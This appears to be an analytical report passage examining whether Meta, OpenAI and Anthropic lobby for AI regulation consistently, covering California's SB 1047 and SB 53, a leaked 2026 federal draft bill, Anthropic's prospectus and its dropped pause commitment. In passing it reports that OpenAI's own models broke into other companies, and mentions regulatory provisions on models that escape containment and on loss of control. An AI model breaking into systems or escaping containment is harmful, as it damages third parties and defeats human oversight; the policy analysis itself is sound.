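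In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the European code of practice. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said Europe was on the wrong path and that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. OpenAI and Google signed it, so a large American developer could accept its terms. But Meta released the weights of its models, which would have made it harder for the company to promise anything about how others used them.

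Less than two weeks later, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it made open, because superintelligence would bring new safety risks. In April 2026 the company released Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence laboratory, without its weights. Meta was now spending far more on AI, and giving away its best model would have helped rivals, including Chinese developers, catch up. Zuckerberg's stated reason was partly consistent with his earlier views, since he had said in 2024 that Meta would stop releasing weights if a model became too dangerous.

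Meta's lobbying is a better test. If Meta opposed strict rules mainly to protect open models, its opposition should have softened once it kept its best model closed. There is little sign that it did. Months later, Meta was still the biggest technology lobbyist in Washington. The comparison is incomplete because Meta may release open models again, lobbies on much besides AI, and published less of its case than its competitors did. Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, noted that Meta, unlike OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, had not publicised its proposals for the White House's AI plan.

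### Strategy, learning or politics?

OpenAI's shift in 2025 is the best evidence in these records for the strategic explanation. Its models were improving and by its own account AGI was nearer, so what it was learning about the technology should have moved it towards stricter rules. The government and the competition had also changed, and those changes favoured weaker rules. OpenAI asked Trump's officials for a voluntary scheme and for the removal of state rules. A sincere company might have made the first request because the officials would have refused anything stronger, but the second went further. Anthropic faced the same administration and opposed a ban on state laws without a federal rule to replace them, so the political climate did not force OpenAI's choice.

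OpenAI's reversal in 2026 is different. The company's own models had broken into other companies, and legislators and safety researchers with no shares in OpenAI were also calling for stricter rules. A company learning from events would have done much the same, but so would one facing lawsuits, new frontier AI laws in three states and an election that might bring in a less friendly Congress. OpenAI asked for compulsory rules, which went further than the voluntary Accord the White House settled on later that month. This is slight evidence against the idea that OpenAI only asks for what the president wants.

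Liability is a better test of the two explanations than audits, because it could cost OpenAI far more. OpenAI wanted protection from liability in March 2025 and again in April 2026. In July, Lehane wrote that policy should concentrate on preventing harm instead of relying mainly on accountability afterwards. That view is defensible, since money cannot undo a catastrophe. But a company that had concluded its models were more dangerous could also have accepted more responsibility for the damage they do, and Lehane's September list of what Congress should require did not include any such responsibility.

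## Does Anthropic lobby in private for what it asks for in public?

Anthropic asks for broadly the same kinds of rules in private as in public, but a draft federal bill that leaked in October 2026 was weaker than Anthropic's published proposals. They differed on when the government may stop a model, who may evaluate models and which state laws would survive. Amodei blames haste for the differences, but the record only partly supports that explanation.

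### Two letters about SB 1047

California's SB 1047 was the first bill on which Anthropic detailed what it would accept. In a July 2024 letter to a legislative committee, headed "support if amended", Anthropic (2024) wrote that it "does not support SB 1047 in its current form".

Anthropic mainly objected to what it called pre-harm enforcement. Under the bill, the state could sue a developer whose safety plan fell short of official standards, even if nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic thought the field was too young for officials to know which precautions work. Its own leaders had spent months writing a safety policy, then found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product.

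Anthropic proposed requiring developers to publish a safety plan but letting them decide what went into it. The state could act before any harm occurred only if a developer failed to publish or follow its plan, made false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

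The liability clause could have cost Anthropic a great deal, and OpenAI later supported a bill that would have limited such liability. Other requests were more convenient for Anthropic. It wanted to drop the plan for a state regulator, extend the deadline for reporting incidents from 72 hours to 15 days, and remove a rule requiring uniform prices for computing power. Anthropic rents computing power from Google and Amazon, which are also its shareholders, so a rule against special prices might have raised its costs.

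Legislators accepted many of the amendments. In August Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom that the bill was now "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". Amodei wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that the company was not certain. He set out the arguments on each side and did not ask Newsom to sign.

People have since described Anthropic's position on SB 1047 in incompatible ways. Lansing wrote that Anthropic publicly opposed the bill, which is accurate for July. Amodei now calls the August letter cautious support, which is also fair. Critics who say Anthropic weakened the bill are right about the effect, because the amendments removed much of the state's power to act before a disaster.

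Anthropic's letters are consistent with wanting a law of this kind but being lukewarm about this one. Anthropic told Governor Newsom that a partly amended version of the bill, which OpenAI and Google still opposed, was probably worth having. It had little reason to say so if it wanted to kill the bill. But it did not ask Newsom to sign the bill, as a company determined to see it become law would have done.

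### The endorsement of SB 53

Anthropic was much less hesitant about SB 53. It endorsed the bill in September 2025, saying that it still preferred federal rules but that AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington" (Anthropic, 2025). According to KQED (2025), it was the first large AI company to back the bill, and it did so before Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, had decided whether to sign it.

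When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it backed a law that lacked something it had called essential a year earlier. In the August 2024 letter, Amodei warned that transparency alone would let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face little except public disapproval. He wanted transparency paired with a stronger incentive, such as liability for catastrophes. SB 53 lets the state fine a developer that breaks its own safety plan, but it has no such liability rule. Endorsing it could be a reasonable compromise after the veto of SB 1047, but SB 53 was also the cheaper of the two bills for Anthropic.

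### The leaked draft and the published proposals

Anthropic asked for much more in June 2026, when it published its Advanced AI Framework alongside Amodei's essay on AI policy. The framework would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. Penalties would rise with a company's worldwide revenue and with repeated violations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

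Amodei wanted compulsory tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and AI that automates AI research. He added that stricter rules might become necessary, Axios reported. That same week, Anthropic told Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one, according to The American Bazaar (2026).

Amodei went further in two essays on slowing frontier development, *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September and its sequel in November. He proposed giving outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, and making developers wait before they use a new model to build the next one.

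The leaked draft was supposed to turn the June framework into legal text. The table compares the draft with what Anthropic had asked for in public before the leak.

| Question | Public proposals | Leaked draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When may the government block a model? | When it poses a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" | When it poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people |
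| Which dangers count? | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, automated AI research | The first three, as grounds for blocking |
| Who evaluates, and who pays? | Independent evaluators, with access like an employee's | Evaluators who certify themselves; the developer may pay them |
| What happens to state laws? | They stand unless Congress passes a "rigorous" law | The bill overrides frontier AI laws, but not those on child safety or civil rights |
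| Can the rules become stricter? | They may have to | Only if Congress passes another law |

The change from "significant" to "imminent" matters most. Suppose evaluators find that a model could guide a competent terrorist through making a dangerous virus, but nobody knows of a terrorist who is using it. The risk is clearly significant, but the developer could argue for weeks about whether it is imminent. Anthropic had already used the "imminent" test in its July 2024 letter, however, so the draft was closer to Anthropic's older public position than to its current one.

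The draft also made blocking a model slow. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, and the court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. Hashim reported that the court would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. That omission favours the side opposing the order, although a judge is unlikely to overlook the harm that prompted the petition.

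The rules on evaluators were weak too. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The draft banned payments that depended on the result, but a developer could get around this by hiring a more lenient evaluator the next time.

Anthropic's draft would have overridden the California, New York and Illinois laws that the company had supported. Hashim noted that the version of the FRONTIER Act then before Congress did much the same. The draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Anthropic has been fairly open about this last point. Its head of state policy, Cesar Fernandez, has said publicly that the power to block models should belong to the federal government. But it is hard to see how a law with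 self-certified evaluators would meet Anthropic's own condition that a federal standard be "rigorous".

Parts of the draft were stronger than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim praised the draft's provisions on developers' security, models that escape containment and the risks of automated AI research. A company that only wanted to avoid obligations would have had no reason to add them.

### The critics and Anthropic's lobbyist

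Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, answered the critics within days. He said that congressional offices had asked what the framework would look like as a bill, and that Anthropic had shared the text with only a few of them. The draft left out some of what the company wanted, partly because the ideas about pacing were too new to put into legal language.

Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI blogger who is often sympathetic to Anthropic's worries, printed the reply and criticized it in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). He accepted that a company may circulate a compromise, but objected that this one was bad and that Anthropic had offered it as a starting point for negotiations.

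Cimino conceded the most on preemption. He said any override of state law should be "scalpel-like" and promised to revise the text so that states kept a role in setting standards for evaluators. He also pointed out that some members of Congress would not vote for a bill unless it limited regulation. Mowshowitz thought this was better than defending the clause, but still unacceptable.

They disagreed more sharply about blocking models. Cimino compared the court procedure to emergency action against dangerous workplaces and chemicals, and argued that a power to halt models needs protection against abuse. Mowshowitz replied that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He added that under the workplace safety law, officials can get a temporary order without notifying the employer. Cimino's comparison therefore supports a power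 that works faster than the one in Anthropic's draft.

Mowshowitz also took the danger of abuse seriously. In June the government had used export controls to force Anthropic's newest models offline without proper procedure. He wanted the government to have a formal power to block a model first, and the developer to be able to challenge the block quickly in court afterwards. This would address both dangers better than the draft did, though a developer could still lose weeks of revenue over a false alarm.

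Accounts also differ on which other powers the government would have kept. Stanciuc reported that the draft barred every other agency and official from suspending a model, while Cimino said that it left national security powers and export controls in place. Both can be right only if the draft exempted those powers from the ban.

Cimino defended the $1 billion and 50-person thresholds by saying that Anthropic had copied them from California law. They do come from that law, SB 53, but it uses them to define the catastrophes that a developer must plan for. The draft used them to limit when anyone could stop a model, so a high threshold would do more harm there. Cimino accepted that it was probably time to reconsider them.

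An honest compromise with legislators would explain the preemption clause fairly well, but not the weak rules on evaluators. The FRONTIER Act, which had Republican and Democratic sponsors, already included standards and licences for evaluators, so Anthropic offered Congress weaker rules than some of its members had proposed.

Fear of the government better explains the blocking clause. Hashim quoted Mowshowitz's view that Anthropic was "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than worried about whether the government could enforce rules on everyone. By October, the Pentagon had blacklisted the company and the Commerce Department had taken its models offline. Someone who sincerely feared advanced AI might still not want to give the same officials broad power to block models. But this fear does not explain the evaluators either, since Congress could have written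 minimum standards into the law and left officials no discretion.

### Amodei's account and the record

In December, Amodei wrote a long reply on X to an advocate of strong AI safeguards who had questioned whether Anthropic's conduct on regulation matched its words. *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), published by the news site 凤凰网 (ifeng), includes the full text in Chinese translation. Amodei insisted that Anthropic advocates the same things in every setting, and he reviewed the company's record since 2024.

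He wrote that he had spent hours a day for several weeks on SB 1047 while running a company of 500 people. He concluded Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company was neutral about it. He therefore drafted several alternative versions himself, discussed them with the bill's sponsors and tried to persuade other companies to drop their opposition. By his account, he nearly succeeded, but the companies decided even the amended bill was too strict. He also phoned the governor. An investor, whom he did not name, threatened Anthropic to make it oppose the bill completely.

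He read economic theory to see whether the accusation of regulatory capture had merit. He was not a neutral judge, but he concluded that capture is real in some industries and that critics were applying the idea to AI in a way that made almost no sense.

Amodei's claims vary in how much support they have from other records.

| Amodei's claim | Support from other records |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic sought changes to SB 1047, then cautiously supported it | Its two letters largely confirm this |
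| He drafted alternatives, lobbied other companies and phoned Newsom | Mostly his own account; the letters show only the proposals that resulted |
| The author of SB 53 had to weaken it | A legislative analysis confirms the weakening, but not the reason |
| Anthropic had drafted a stronger version of SB 53 | His own account |
| Anthropic fought federal preemption | His public essay and the company's statements confirm this |
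| Anthropic pushed for stronger laws in five more states | News reports confirm its support in Massachusetts; the rest is his own account |

The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 lists several late changes. Legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also let developers give the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments for internally used models instead of publishing the assessments. The analysis lists Anthropic as a supporter of the bill but does not identify who asked for the changes.

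Amodei's explanation is that the bill's author needed at least one other large company to stop opposing it. That is plausible, but the final law, SB 53, also excludes contractors from whistleblower rules and allows 15 days for incident reports, both of which Anthropic had requested in its 2024 letter on SB 1047. Other developers surely wanted the same provisions, so the match does not show that Anthropic asked for them again, but it does show that not every weakness in the law was a concession to someone else.

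The record on preemption is clearer. In June 2025, Amodei argued in the New York Times for federal transparency rules instead of a ten-year freeze on state laws (CryptoSlate, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*). In Massachusetts, Fernandez praised the Senate's bill for raising "the bar on AI safety", while OpenAI objected to it (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*). Amodei also said Anthropic had pursued laws stronger than SB 53 in Florida, Tennessee, Utah and Louisiana.

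He accepted responsibility for two mistakes, writing that Anthropic should not have packaged the leaked draft so that it looked like a complete bill, and that the preemption clause was too broad. He wrote that he had not read the draft because it was a quick attempt to help a few congressional offices, and that he would have read every word twice if it had been a serious push to pass a law.

This is believable, since a chief executive preparing a stock market listing might well leave a discussion draft to his staff. But on the day of the leak, an Anthropic spokesperson described the draft's contents as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", Bot Mutiny reported. The company called the draft unfinished only after critics attacked it.

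Hasty drafting could easily produce an overbroad preemption clause, but it is a less likely explanation for a court procedure with several separate protections for the developer, which somebody must have thought about.

Amodei defended the idea behind that procedure. He argued that an agency with unlimited power to block models may become lax because it doesn't have to explain its decisions, while one that has to persuade a judge must prepare a careful case. A rule that sounds lenient could therefore be stricter in practice. He also asked critics not to assume that Anthropic was protecting its profits whenever it disagreed with them, since it has practical experience of training and releasing models.

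This argument has some merit, and Anthropic had just seen what an agency can do without a proper procedure. But the Food and Drug Administration can keep a drug off the market without first going to court, and few companies call it lax. Courts can also make an agency explain its decisions without ignoring its expertise, as "without deference" would roughly require them to do.

Amodei promised that Anthropic would now support all the main ideas in his November essay, including compulsory audits, embedded evaluators and federal rules that act mainly as a minimum for the states. He said the company would back bills that fitted these ideas or propose amendments to them. This promise makes his claim of consistency easier to test, because if Anthropic's amendments become public, anyone can compare them with the essay.

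### What the company told investors

Anthropic's prospectus became public about ten days after the draft leaked. In the passages Lansing quotes, Anthropic describes regulation as a burden, not an advantage over rivals. It warns that the measures it supports "would apply to us" and could affect when it releases new models.

It also warned investors that regulators could use its safety disclosures to justify "more stringent requirements applicable to us compared to less transparent competitors". That is franker than Anthropic's public account, which presents transparency as a duty that places little burden on companies. The August 2024 letter described transparency about safety plans as having "very few downsides".

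The two statements are compatible, because a law that makes every developer disclose the same facts would remove the disadvantage of being unusually open. Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason to want such a law, even if it also believes in the law. This motive is milder than wanting to shut out newcomers, and the prospectus supports it much better.

Anthropic also told investors that its political activity could provoke "disproportionate regulatory action". This warning is consistent with the draft bill, which would have protected the company from that risk. But a list of risks is poor evidence of the benefits a company expects, because companies aren't sued for failing to mention that a law might help them.

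### Promises to slow down

The limits Anthropic sets on itself are a better guide than what it tells legislators, because it can adopt them without anyone's vote. Its record here is mixed. In February 2026, it refused the Pentagon's demand but also dropped its unilateral commitments to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

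This is the prisoner's dilemma again, and it is a serious argument. But Anthropic could just as easily have made it in 2023, when it first made the commitments. By 2026, competition was fiercer and Anthropic had far more to lose by stopping. A promise to pause is useful mainly in those conditions, so dropping it then clearly fails the self-binding test.

Anthropic had described this danger itself two months earlier, in a post about complying with SB 53, where it wrote that the law ensures commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later once models get more capable". The same post explained that the law did not protect the promise to pause, because Anthropic had put its legal obligations in a new compliance framework and kept its older safety policy, which contained the promise, as a voluntary document. Anthropic abandoned the promise openly, and SB 53 did not prevent it from doing so.

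On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February decision, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

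The signatories included safety researchers who want AI development to slow down and accelerationists who want it to speed up. They almost certainly disagreed about what Anthropic should do instead, so the number of signatures is evidence of wide distrust more than of agreement on a remedy. The charge of racing accurately describes Anthropic's conduct, and the company does not really deny it. In a passage Lansing quoted, Anthropic calls its strategy "a calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming anyway, safety-focused developers should be at the frontier.

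Twelve days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next large model by at least six weeks, until January. It wanted the time to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers intend. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and it would wait 14 days before using each new model for research on making AI more capable.

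The delay seems to have done little to postpone dangerous capabilities. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) and estimated that it would postpone them by a median of two to three days, about a twentieth of the delay's length. Anthropic's smaller experiments continue during the delay, and its competitors have not stopped.

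In judging Anthropic's sincerity, the delay's harm to its business matters more than the effect on the world. Six weeks is a long time in a market where leads last for months, and a company about to sell shares has good reason not to announce that its next product will be late. But the announcement came soon after a damaging public statement and just before a new Congress, so Anthropic could also hope to gain from it. The delay is therefore moderate evidence of conviction, and stronger evidence than endorsing any bill that only requires what the company already does.

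The forecast also gives some support to Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise to pause, since one company stopping alone apparently achieves very little. If Anthropic's leaders believe that, they should want a law that makes everyone slow down, which Amodei now asks for. The company's record is weaker on its own restraints, because the new ones are as easy to abandon as the old ones. SB 53 offers a modest fix, since it requires a large developer to follow its published compliance framework and explain any important change to it. If Anthropic moved the 14-day wait into that framework, California could fine it for breaking the rule. The fine would be at most $1 million, but Anthropic would also have to publicly disclose and explain any decision to drop the wait.
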